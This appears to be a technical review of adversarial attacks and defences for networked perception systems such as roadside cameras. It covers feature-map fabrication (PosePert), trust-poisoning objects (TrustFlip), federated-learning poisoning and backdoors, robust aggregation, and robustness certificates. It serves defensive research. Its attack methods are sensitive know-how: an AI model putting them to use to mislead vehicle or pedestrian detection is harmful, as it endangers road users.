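$$\min_\theta\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The model is likely to forget old attacks when their weights are zero. Keeping the weights above zero prevents it from ignoring those attacks, but it may still have to compromise. In the example, if the outline and the stripes each have a weight of ½, an attacker who reverses one of them produces a tie. The model needs another cue, such as the way people move. With three equally weighted cues, reversing one still leaves a total of +⅓, which gives the right answer.

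Training takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. Each attack takes about 11 passes through the network, so running five attacks on every training image takes about 55 passes per image. The operator can choose one attack at random for each image to keep this at about 11, but the model then trains on each attack less often. Reusing saved adversarial images takes even less computation, but they were designed for an earlier version of the model. An attacker can design new images for the current version, so training should also use images designed for that version.

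Before sending out each update, the operator should also test the compressed model that will run on the camera against every attack on the list, using both foggy and clear images. Savva and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8-bit quantisation greatly reduced the benefit of adversarial training. The operator should also check the training images, because anyone who can trigger the detector can get their own images into the collection.

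## How can one compromised device mislead the others?

A compromised device can send false observations to the others, give the attacker a copy of the model they all run, or corrupt the training of their next model. Comparing the devices' observations exposes many crude attacks, but it often misses small changes, and an attacker can exploit it to get an uncompromised device excluded. Most of the evidence comes from vehicles that share LiDAR data in simulation, so the figures are only a rough guide to networks of cameras.

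### What the devices send one another

In collaborative perception, a device can share its observations before, after or partway through processing. In early fusion it sends raw sensor data, which keeps the most detail but needs a lot of bandwidth. In late fusion it sends finished detections, such as a box around a pedestrian. In intermediate fusion it runs the first part of its model and sends a feature map, which is a grid of the area seen from above where each cell holds numbers describing what is there. The receiver combines the maps and runs the rest of the model on the result. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes intermediate fusion as the dominant approach.

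Late fusion is easy to attack because the attacker only has to send a false box. Intermediate fusion is harder to attack because the attacker has to find feature values that the rest of the model will turn into the box they want, while the feature maps from uncompromised devices counteract the false ones.

In a simplified example, one number in each cell measures the evidence for a pedestrian. The receiver averages the maps from three devices and reports a pedestrian wherever the average is above 0.5. In a cell with a pedestrian, the two uncompromised devices each send 0.9. If the compromised device sends −0.6, the average is 0.4 and the receiver misses the pedestrian. In an empty cell, the uncompromised devices send 0. If the compromised device sends 1.8, the average is 0.6 and the receiver reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

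Real feature maps contain many numbers per cell, and the model combines them with learned weights. The attacker therefore searches for a change δ to its own map that produces the wanted output:

$$y'=g\big(f(V),\;f(A)+\delta,\;f(X_1),\dots,f(X_N)\big).$$

Here f(V) is the receiver's own map, f(A) is the attacker's, f(X₁) to f(X_N) are the other devices' maps, and g combines them all and detects objects. δ doesn't have to come from anything a sensor could see, so it can be far larger than the effect of changing a camera image. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the compromised device has a valid identity.

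### Shifting a car by half a metre

Earlier attacks added or removed whole objects, but other vehicles can often contradict these changes. Zhang and colleagues' PosePert attack instead shifts the perceived position of a car the receiver already detects. It calculates the LiDAR points that the car would produce at the false position, runs them through the first part of the model and multiplies the resulting features by a factor β. A small network then corrects the result.

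The amplification matters because honest vehicles see the car where it really is. In one example, with β at 1, the detected box hardly moved and its overlap with the false position was 0.31. Raising β to 1.5 increased the overlap to 0.71, but larger values of β eventually distorted the box. The whole calculation took 36 milliseconds on a server, fast enough to prepare a new false map for every frame.

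In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected box overlapped the false one by more than half in 75% to 94% of simulated cases and in 76% of cases built from real-road recordings. To cause unsafe driving, the attacker shifted the car's detected position consistently over three frames, keeping it within half a metre of the true position. This caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres in the receiving vehicle, whose prediction of the car's path was typically wrong by 3 to 5 metres. The receiving vehicle could therefore mistake a car in the next lane for one changing lanes.

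The predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiving vehicle in 19% to 50% of the simulated scenarios, but in 7% to 11% of those from real roads. The attack may not be weaker on real data, because the false path had further to move there before it counted as dangerous. Without an attack, the closest predicted distance averaged about 7 metres in the real scenarios and less than 5 metres in the simulated ones.

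Zhang and colleagues also tested how the receiving vehicle reacted in a driving simulator. The attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs and cut the vehicle's speed by about half within a second on average. In another test, the attack made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane it was blocking, and the vehicle braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs. Both tests had few runs. A small shift in position could also matter at the junction, where half a metre can separate a pedestrian waiting on the kerb from one stepping into the road.

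Existing defences mostly missed these attacks. CAD compares the vehicles' maps of free and occupied space, and reacts only when they conflict over an area of at least about 2.7 square metres. Moving a four-metre car half a metre sideways creates a newly occupied strip of only 2 square metres. LUCIA and MADE flag unusual feature maps, but the attack changes far less than 1% of the map. With thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, the three defences caught 4% to 13% of the attacks on driving scenarios, compared with the 5% that random alarms at that rate would catch.

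Zhang and colleagues propose PoseGuard, a defence that compares only the features inside the boxes of objects that could affect driving. It caught 58% to 84% of the simulated scenario attacks and about half of those on real-road data, and added less than 5 milliseconds per frame. However, it mainly detects the amplification. When they left out the amplification and the correcting network, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks, and these attacks still moved the box 42% to 68% of the time. An adaptive attacker could accept that lower success rate to avoid detection. PoseGuard also doesn't work out where the car really is when it raises an alarm.

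### Finding the compromised device

If several devices are compromised, comparing each one with the majority can fail. The receiving vehicle's own view may not be a safe reference either, since an attacker can interfere with its sensor. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore use the last frame that the system accepted as their reference. Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), measures the similarity between the objects in that frame, D_ref, and those in the new one, D:

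$$J=\frac{M}{|D|+|D_{\text{ref}}|-M},$$

where M is the number of boxes that match. In their simulated scenes, J was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one. PRBI starts looking for attackers when J falls below 0.35.

It splits the devices into two groups, combines the feature maps within each group and compares both results with the reference. Each device in a group that passes gets one pass. After N frames with n devices, where device i has βᵢ passes, PRBI estimates the number of attackers as

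$$m=\log_2\left(\frac{nN}{\sum_i \beta_i}\right).$$

If a quarter of the individual checks have passed, the estimated number of attackers, m, is 2, because a random group has roughly a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of containing none of k attackers. A Bayesian calculation uses each device's record to estimate the probability that it is honest. PRBI then rounds m down, puts that many of the most suspicious devices in one group and puts the rest in the other. If m is too low, at least one attacker remains among the rest, so both groups fail and m rises. Once all the attackers are in the suspicious group, the other group passes and m falls again.

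Yu and colleagues tested PRBI with two malicious vehicles out of five. A PGD attack cut average precision (AP), the equivalent of mAP for a single class of object, from 80.7% to 17.0%, and PRBI restored it to 68.9%. A vehicle using only its own sensor scored 56.4%, so sharing data was still useful when PRBI was in place. According to the abstract, PRBI restores precision to between 79% and 87% of its level before the attack, but in the tables this range is the share of the lost precision that PRBI regained.

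PRBI needed an average of 2.5 extra checks per frame, compared with about 7 for two earlier methods. It took two to four frames on average to identify the attackers among five vehicles, about 100 frames among 15, and up to 500 among 20. Yu and colleagues don't give times in seconds, but at ten frames per second these delays would be under half a second, about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds. In the meantime, PRBI uses only vehicles that have passed at least one check, so the receiver isn't fully exposed during the delay.

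A more serious limitation is that J depends on all the objects in the scene. If an attacker hides a pedestrian in a scene of ten objects and the other nine still match, J is 9/(9 + 10 − 9), or 0.9, and PRBI would not react. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves J this high has not affected perception enough to do irreversible harm. PosePert is a counterexample, because a small shift to one car was enough to cause hard braking.

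PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct and that attackers never pass a check while it is trying to identify them. It identified all the attackers even when they attacked only every third or fifth frame. A harder test would have the attackers take turns, so that one could behave honestly and pass checks while another attacked.

### Trust scores with several attackers

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, give each device a trust score and reduce the influence of those with low scores. The score combines three measures:

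$$t_i=0.3\,t_i^{\text{global}}+0.5\,t_i^{\text{local}}+0.2\,t_i^{\text{struct}}.$$

The global part compares the whole feature map with the other devices' maps. The local part covers regions where the receiver has strong signals but its interpretation of them is uncertain. The structural part measures how closely the spatial pattern in those regions resembles the receiver's own.

The global part alone is vulnerable when there are several attackers. It uses each device's average distance d from the others:

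$$t_i^{\text{global}}=1-\frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j}.$$

Suppose five devices each send one number, 0 if they are honest and 10 if they are attackers. With one attacker, the attacker's average distance from the other devices is 10 and each honest device's is 2.5, so the attacker gets a trust score of 0 and each honest device gets 0.75. With two attackers, the honest devices' score falls to 0.33. With three, the attackers are the majority, so they score 0.33 and the honest devices score 0. In practice, GLST protects the receiver's own score from this effect.

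He et al. tested the defences on simulated LiDAR data with an attack called Pretend Benign. The attack keeps the attacker's features similar to those from honest devices where detection confidence is high, and makes harmful changes where the receiver is uncertain. Average precision was 91% without an attack. LUCIA, which relies on distances between feature maps, worked well against one attacker but not against two or more.

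| Number of attackers | AP, no defence | AP, ROBOSAC | AP, LUCIA | AP, GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 49% | 85% | 82% |
| 2 | 22% | 75% | 25% | 79% |
| 3 | 17% | 66% | 13% | 67% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 11% | 67% |

ROBOSAC tries different subsets of devices until it finds one whose combined result agrees with the receiver's own. Oddly, its score is much higher with two attackers than with one, and He and colleagues don't explain why. Under PGD, GLST's AP was 81% with one attacker and 68% with four, while LUCIA's was 85% with one and zero with four.

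These are strong results for GLST, but the attackers worked independently and didn't try to get high trust scores. Most of GLST's calculations have usable gradients, so an adaptive attacker could include the trust score in the attack's loss. He and colleagues describe GLST as lightweight but give no processing time, so its delay is unknown.

GLST can cope with many attackers partly because it assumes that the receiver is honest and uses the receiver's view as a reference. This may penalise the most useful devices. If the roadside camera sees a pedestrian hidden from an approaching car, its feature map should differ from the car's where the pedestrian is. A test with no attackers, in which only one device can see the pedestrian, would show how much of that information GLST discards.

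### Getting an honest device excluded

An attacker can also exploit trust scores without compromising any device. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed objects that look different to LiDAR from different directions. One is two parallel boards, each about as long as a car. A laser beam from directly behind passes between the boards and hits the road, but from the side the object resembles a car. A vehicle behind it honestly reports no car while the others report one, so the defence treats the honest vehicle as suspicious because it disagrees.

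The attack, called TrustFlip, worked best against defences that react to a disagreement about a single object. The table gives the attack's highest success rate against each defence in simulation, and how often that defence penalised the honest vehicle when only an ordinary car was present. Rates are per frame, except for MATE, which updates trust over ten frames and has rates per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary car | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with TrustReflect |
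|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |

The attack lowered AP by up to 6 percentage points. Excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame lowered it by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model. These averages understate the danger if the excluded vehicle is the only one that can see a pedestrian.

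Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, TrustReflect. Each vehicle runs the defence on its own observations and marks any suspicious region as uncertain. The others then ignore that region when they calculate trust. This greatly reduced the attack's success (last column), but a compromised device could mark the area around a pedestrian as uncertain and withhold information about the pedestrian without losing trust.

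ROBOSAC rarely excluded the targeted vehicle, because one disputed object hardly changes the whole list of detections. But the same tolerance could let a single invented car through. Liu and colleagues found this trade-off across the defences they studied. The ones that react strongly to small inconsistencies are generally easier to turn against an honest vehicle.

Liu and colleagues also built two simple full-size versions of the objects and scanned them with a real LiDAR on a closed road. A detector missed each object from behind and found it from the side. The vehicles were stationary, so the test confirms that detection depends on the viewpoint, but not that the complete attack works in traffic.

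### When honest devices disagree

Honest devices can disagree because of fog, position errors or differences between their sensors. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes that most studies of position errors, delays and lost connections have left out malicious participants. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) treats such faults as often predictable and manageable through good design. That may be true of each fault alone, but a consistency check has to classify a disagreement without information about its cause.

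Message delays make it hard to set a threshold that catches the attack. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond delay. If the receiver doesn't correct for that movement, an honest message puts the car nearly three times as far from its true position as PosePert does. A threshold loose enough to accept the honest message would also accept the attack.

The 2026 experiments on real-road recordings come closest to testing this combination, because they add an attack to data with real sensor noise and calibration errors. CAD caught 47% to 73% of PosePert's single-frame attacks in simulation but only 21.5% on the real-road data. CAD's maps disagreed so often even without an attack that Zhang and colleagues had to set a high threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

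MATE had a similar problem. With an ordinary car, it penalised the honest vehicle in 27.8% of the real-road scenarios, compared with 12.9% in simulation. TrustFlip raised the real-road rate to 55.2%, so the difference between an ordinary car and an attack shrank from 75 percentage points in simulation to 27 on real roads. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy detections and tracking. MADE was more stable, and its real-road rate was about 9% with an ordinary car and 44% under attack.

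Consistency checks can still work with imperfect sensors, but a threshold chosen in simulation may not suit a real road. The simulated and real datasets also differ in traffic and sensor positions, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much each source of disagreement contributes. Neither study varied the weather. A better test for the junction would run the same attack in clear air and fog, with known position and timing errors, and count both missed attacks and wrongly excluded devices.

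The experiments with PosePert, PRBI, GLST and TrustFlip all used LiDAR. A network of cameras could have the same basic weakness, since a camera-based model can also produce a feature map that an attacker can change before sending. The success and detection rates are much less likely to carry over to cameras. LiDAR measures distance directly, while a single camera has to estimate it, so position estimates from uncompromised cameras would probably vary more. That would make a half-metre shift harder to detect.

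TrustFlip's hollow object depends on how lasers travel, but cameras can also produce conflicting detections when they view the same person from different angles. If someone wears a jacket with an adversarial pattern only on the back, a roadside camera behind them might miss them while cameras in front detect them. The roadside camera's trust score might then fall. Liu and colleagues leave tests that combine cameras and LiDAR to future work.

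### One model on every device

An attack designed on one copy of a shared model may work on all the others, because the copies have the same parameters and therefore the same gradients. An attacker who owns one of the devices doesn't need to steal a copy. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the perception model.

The attack may not work on every device, because views and lighting differ. But an attacker can prepare for those differences with expectation over transformation. A shared model also weakens consistency checks. If a poster fools every camera in the same way, their detections agree and pass the check.

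Using different models at different junctions could reduce the risk that every junction in a city fails, though not necessarily the risk that at least one does. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working on any one model, and the city has 12 junctions. If they all run the same model under identical conditions, there is a 30% chance that all 12 fail and a 70% chance that none does. If each runs a different model and the failures are independent, the chance that all 12 fail is less than one in a million, but the chance that at least one fails is almost 99%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

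Using different models helps more when several cameras watch the same crossing. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would fool both of two cameras 9% of the time if they ran different models, compared with 30% if they shared one. Real models learn from similar data and have similar weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller.

Evidence is mixed on how much running different models on different devices reduces the risk that one attack will work on all of them. In Ma and colleagues' tests with traffic signs, the older pixel-based attack rarely transferred to other detectors, but their posters often did. The patterned shirts in Liang and colleagues' tests failed against newer models, so replacing an old model may help until someone designs a new pattern. Compressing the same model in different ways provides less variety, because attacks often transfer between its compressed and full-precision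 versions.

Using different models did not help against PosePert in the one case Zhang and colleagues tested. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the receiver used a different network for the first part of its model, and 73.3% when it used the same one. The system converts both networks' features into a common format so that the vehicles can work together, and this conversion preserved the false position. An adversarial patch has to fool each camera's network before this step, so the result provides little evidence about patches.

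Using a different path-prediction model, which runs after the tracker, didn't protect vehicles either. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks using one prediction model and tried them on vehicles with another. In simulation, 38% to 50% of these attacks produced a dangerously close predicted path, compared with 25% to 46% when the models matched. The second model still received the same false positions from the tracker.

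Using several models also takes more work, because the operator has to test, compress and update each one. A city might therefore benefit more from using two models at each important crossing than from giving every junction its own model.

### How a poisoned update spreads

In each round of federated learning, the server sends every camera the current model, averages the updates that the cameras return and sends out the new model:

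$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

Here θ_t contains the current parameters, Δᵢ is the change to them that camera i computed from its own images, and n is the number of cameras. In practice, the server may give more weight to cameras with more images.

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a review, describes several ways a malicious participant can interfere, including altering its training data, changing its update directly or inserting a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer when a certain trigger appears. Malicious images fed to test-time adaptation affect the model that is adapting, but a poisoned update can affect every camera that installs the next shared model.

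Keeping the images local makes such an attack harder to detect. The server receives only the update, so it can't check whether an unusual camera's images are foggy, wrongly labelled or invented.

### Robust averaging and the night camera

Suppose ten cameras send updates for one parameter. Eight daytime cameras send +1. One honest night camera sends −3, because darkness calls for a different value, and one attacker also sends −3. The ordinary average is

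$$\frac{8\times 1+2\times(-3)}{10}=0.2.$$

The attacker could do much more damage by sending −103, which would lower the average to −9.8. Robust averaging limits the influence of such extreme values. One method uses the median, which is 1 whether the attacker sends −3 or −103. However, the median also removes the night camera's influence.

The honest cameras' average is 5/9, or about 0.56. If the attacker sends −3, the poisoned average is 0.2, which is 0.36 away from the honest average, while the median is 0.44 away. Using the median therefore produces a slightly larger error than leaving the poisoned average in place. The median becomes the better choice when the attacker sends a more extreme value.

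A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Attacker sends −3 | Attacker sends −103 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −9.8 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 1 | 1 |

Removing one value from each end gives a result close to the average of the honest devices here. But this requires knowing that there is only one attacker. If the server allows for two and removes two values from each end, it also discards the night camera's value.

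Unequal data also let a careful attacker shift the median further. Suppose nine honest updates are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.4, so their median is 1. An attacker who adds a value at the low end lowers the median to 0.95. If unequal data widen the spread to between 0.2 and 1.8, the same attack lowers it to 0.9. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round of training.

A real update contains millions of parameters, so the night camera's update and the attacker's would probably differ in many of them even if they matched on this one. The server could test the model with and without each unusual update on a small set of trusted night images. An update that improves the results is probably worth keeping, although the test could miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in those images. The server could also group cameras by conditions and take the median within each group. That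 would work only if most cameras in every group were uncompromised, so it wouldn't help a city with only one night camera.

### Training robust models on unequal data

Even without an attacker, federated learning is harder when data are uneven across devices. *FedACT* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 using ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. With ordinary averaging, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 44.5% as the devices' data became more uneven. With another method, LocalAdamW, it fell from 70.2% to 59.7%, which is still higher than ordinary averaging achieved on the least uneven data. An operator should therefore try other training methods before blaming the data alone.

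Devices can also use adversarial training on their own images to make the shared model more robust. *RobQFL* (2025) tested how unequal data affect this approach, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A combined robustness score fell from 0.151 when the devices had similar data to 0.077 when the researchers sorted the data before dividing them among the devices.

A likely reason is that each device trains on only some kinds of images. If a camera has images of cars but almost none of cyclists, it can't learn much about the small changes that make a model confuse the two. Averaging its update with those of other cameras may not fully make up for the missing images. *RobQFL* suggests giving the devices a small shared set of images, possibly synthetic. For the junctions, this set could include foggy and night-time scenes that the city is free to share.

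The result is weak evidence about real cameras because the experiment used quantum machine learning and very small images. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could be quite different for an ordinary object detector.

Adversarial training could also conflict with robust averaging. It takes so much computation that perhaps only a few cameras could run it. Their updates might then differ from the majority's for the same reason as the night camera's, and taking the median could remove much of the robustness they had learned. The city could avoid this by training adversarially on a central server with images it is allowed to collect, but it would lose some of the variety in training images that made federated learning attractive.

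## How do robustness certificates work, and how far do they scale?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter a model's answer for an image. Exact verification can provide one for a small network but takes too long for a large one. Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size but must run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image. Lipschitz-bounded networks need only one run, though they certify fewer images than smoothing. The largest ones, with 2 billion parameters, certify 41% of ImageNet photographs against very small changes and 22% against changes seven times as large.

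Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the roadside model confidently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, a certificate guarantees only that perturbations within the certified radius won't change that label. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and the prediction is certified at the chosen radius.

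### Exact verification

A verifier takes a network, an image and a bound ε, and tries to prove that no change to the image within ε alters the network's answer. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a change that alters the answer. Complete verification is hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off. Once the verifier fixes which ones are on, the network becomes linear, and finding the most harmful change is easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and image classifiers have far more than 300 ReLUs. The verifier can skip many of these patterns. For example, if a ReLU's input stays between 2 and 5 whatever the attacker does, that ReLU is always on, so the verifier can ignore every pattern in which it is off. The difficulty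 comes from ReLUs whose input can change sign.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and one is unlikely to exist, although particular networks and images may still be easy to verify. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can represent any logical formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as a logical AND, and 1 − a acts as NOT. For a network built this way, checking whether some input changes its answer amounts to checking whether some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. (A full proof must also deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

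Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a simpler region that contains its graph. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the usual region is the triangle between the graph and a straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. A proof that holds for all the allowed outputs also holds for the real network. But the approximation error accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier often returns "unknown" for images that are in fact robust.

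Brau and colleagues consider even these verifiers too slow for real-time use. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for models that label every pixel, the leading verification competitions include only simple networks with fewer than a million parameters.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The result is a new classifier,

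$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the top class wins with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2.

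The formula comes from the worst case, where the top class loses its majority after the smallest possible change to the image. Moving the image by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. The top class loses votes fastest when a flat boundary separates the inputs where f predicts it from those where f predicts another class, and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. If f predicts the top class for a noisy copy with probability p, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and the attacker must move the image that far to reduce the top class's share of the vote to one half. No other arrangement of f's predictions with the same p lets the attacker do this with a smaller change.

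The certificate covers g, not f, so the roadside computer would have to take the noisy vote during operation too. The network also has to classify noisy images accurately. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tested ordinary smoothing on ImageNet with σ at 0.5. With a network trained on noisy images, the vote had a certified majority for the correct class on 56.5% of photographs. With a network trained only on clean images, the figure was 0.4%. Certifying an existing model will therefore usually require retraining it.

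### What smoothing costs

Nobody knows the exact probability that the top class wins, so the operator estimates a lower bound from a sample. The best possible sample is one in which all n copies agree. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. For 99.9% confidence, the lower bound is the p at which pⁿ equals 0.001:

$$p=0.001^{1/n}.$$

The table gives the resulting radius for σ = 0.25, with a network that takes 10 milliseconds per copy.

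| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 17 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in copies adds less to the radius than the last. Disagreement among the model's predictions limits the radius even more. If the model assigns a different label to 5% of the copies, 100,000 copies support a radius of only about 0.41. Doubling σ would double the radius at the same level of agreement, but predictions agree less often when the copies are noisier.

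A graphics card can process many copies in one batch, which shortens these times considerably. Lin and colleagues measured about 124 seconds for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph on an A100, a data-centre card. Small devices have too little memory and too few processors to gain much from batching.

The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the risk requires many more copies. When all copies agree, however, lowering the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. The number of copies needed even before lowering the risk is a more serious obstacle.

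### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L gives a certificate from a single run. Let F(x) be the network's list of class scores, y the winning class and j any other. An input change δ moves the list of scores by some vector v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between the two scores therefore changes by

$$|v_y-v_j|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\lVert v\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

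The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the change raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. To overturn the answer, the attacker has to close the gap to the runner-up, which is the margin. No change with a norm below

$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can do this. If L is 1 and the winner leads by 0.7, the radius is about 0.49. The device already has the scores, so the certificate costs one subtraction and one division.

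The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, so a large margin alone doesn't guarantee a large radius. For example, multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L of an ordinary network is NP-hard. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first number it receives and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which would make the certified radius about a million times too small.

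Designers avoid this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any sequence of them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty during training, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so the strict guarantee is lost. The second uses a formula to build an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. This adds computation throughout training, but the device can usually store the finished matrix rather than recompute it. The third changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

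Attention, the central operation in transformers, does not fit this scheme. It multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input values grow. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Training also has to produce large margins, because a network with a small constant and tiny margins has correct but useless certificates. One common loss, max(0, √2Lε − margin), penalises every image whose certified radius is below ε. A small constant makes large margins harder to achieve, since the network can't change its scores quickly between similar images of different classes. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet et al., 2026) adjusts the constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In one experiment, this happened at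 a constant of about 32, and the resulting network was much more accurate than one with a constant of 1. But a larger constant generally makes a network more sensitive to perturbations.

### How LipNeXt keeps its constant at 1

LipNeXt (Hu et al., January 2026) scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to as many as 2 billion parameters. Earlier designs mostly stayed below about 100 million because keeping their layers orthogonal took too much computation.

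Its training step multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. Calculating a rotation exactly takes a lot of computation for a large matrix, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of a series approximate it closely. For a rotation of 0.01 radians in two dimensions, keeping three terms stretches the result by about one part in 800 million. These errors accumulate over training, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, or full pass through the training data.

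The network also needs a way to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Convolutional networks do this with small filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a filter just shifts the channel. LipNeXt therefore drops filters and shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, some up, some down, some left and some right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. One block of the network computes

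$$Z=\operatorname{abs}_\beta\Big(M R^{\top}\,\mathcal S\big(R(X+p)\big)+b\Big).$$

Here X is the block's input, p marks each position in the image, 𝒮 is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices, and b is an offset. The function abs_β takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. None of these operations can move two inputs further apart, so the block's constant is at most 1. Removing the shift lowered the accuracy of a version trained on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2% on unattacked images.

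A computer stores each matrix with limited precision, so the matrices are never perfectly orthogonal. The largest network applies an orthogonal matrix 96 times over its 32 layers. If each one stretched its input by 0.1%, the true constant could reach 1.10, and the certified radii would be about a tenth too large. An operator can check this by computing the largest singular value of every stored matrix and using the product of these values as L. The check matters more after quantisation, because rounding the weights makes the matrices less orthogonal.

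### Do larger Lipschitz networks keep improving?

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks on ImageNet for two radii. The table compares these networks with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, LiResNet and BRONet. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by certified robust accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | ε = 36/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
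| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At ε = 1, LipNeXt improves substantially on LiResNet. At ε = 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but their table includes a version of BRONet that comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt. That version has less than a twentieth of the parameters and reaches its score because it was trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. LipNeXt was trained without such images on ImageNet and might also improve with them.

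Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. Hu and colleagues describe the gains from scale as non-saturating. Their evidence comes mainly from smaller experiments on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in which they widened or deepened the network. The next table shows certified robust accuracy at ε = 1.

| Parameters, approximately | Wider, with 32 layers | Deeper, with a width of 2,048 |
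|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

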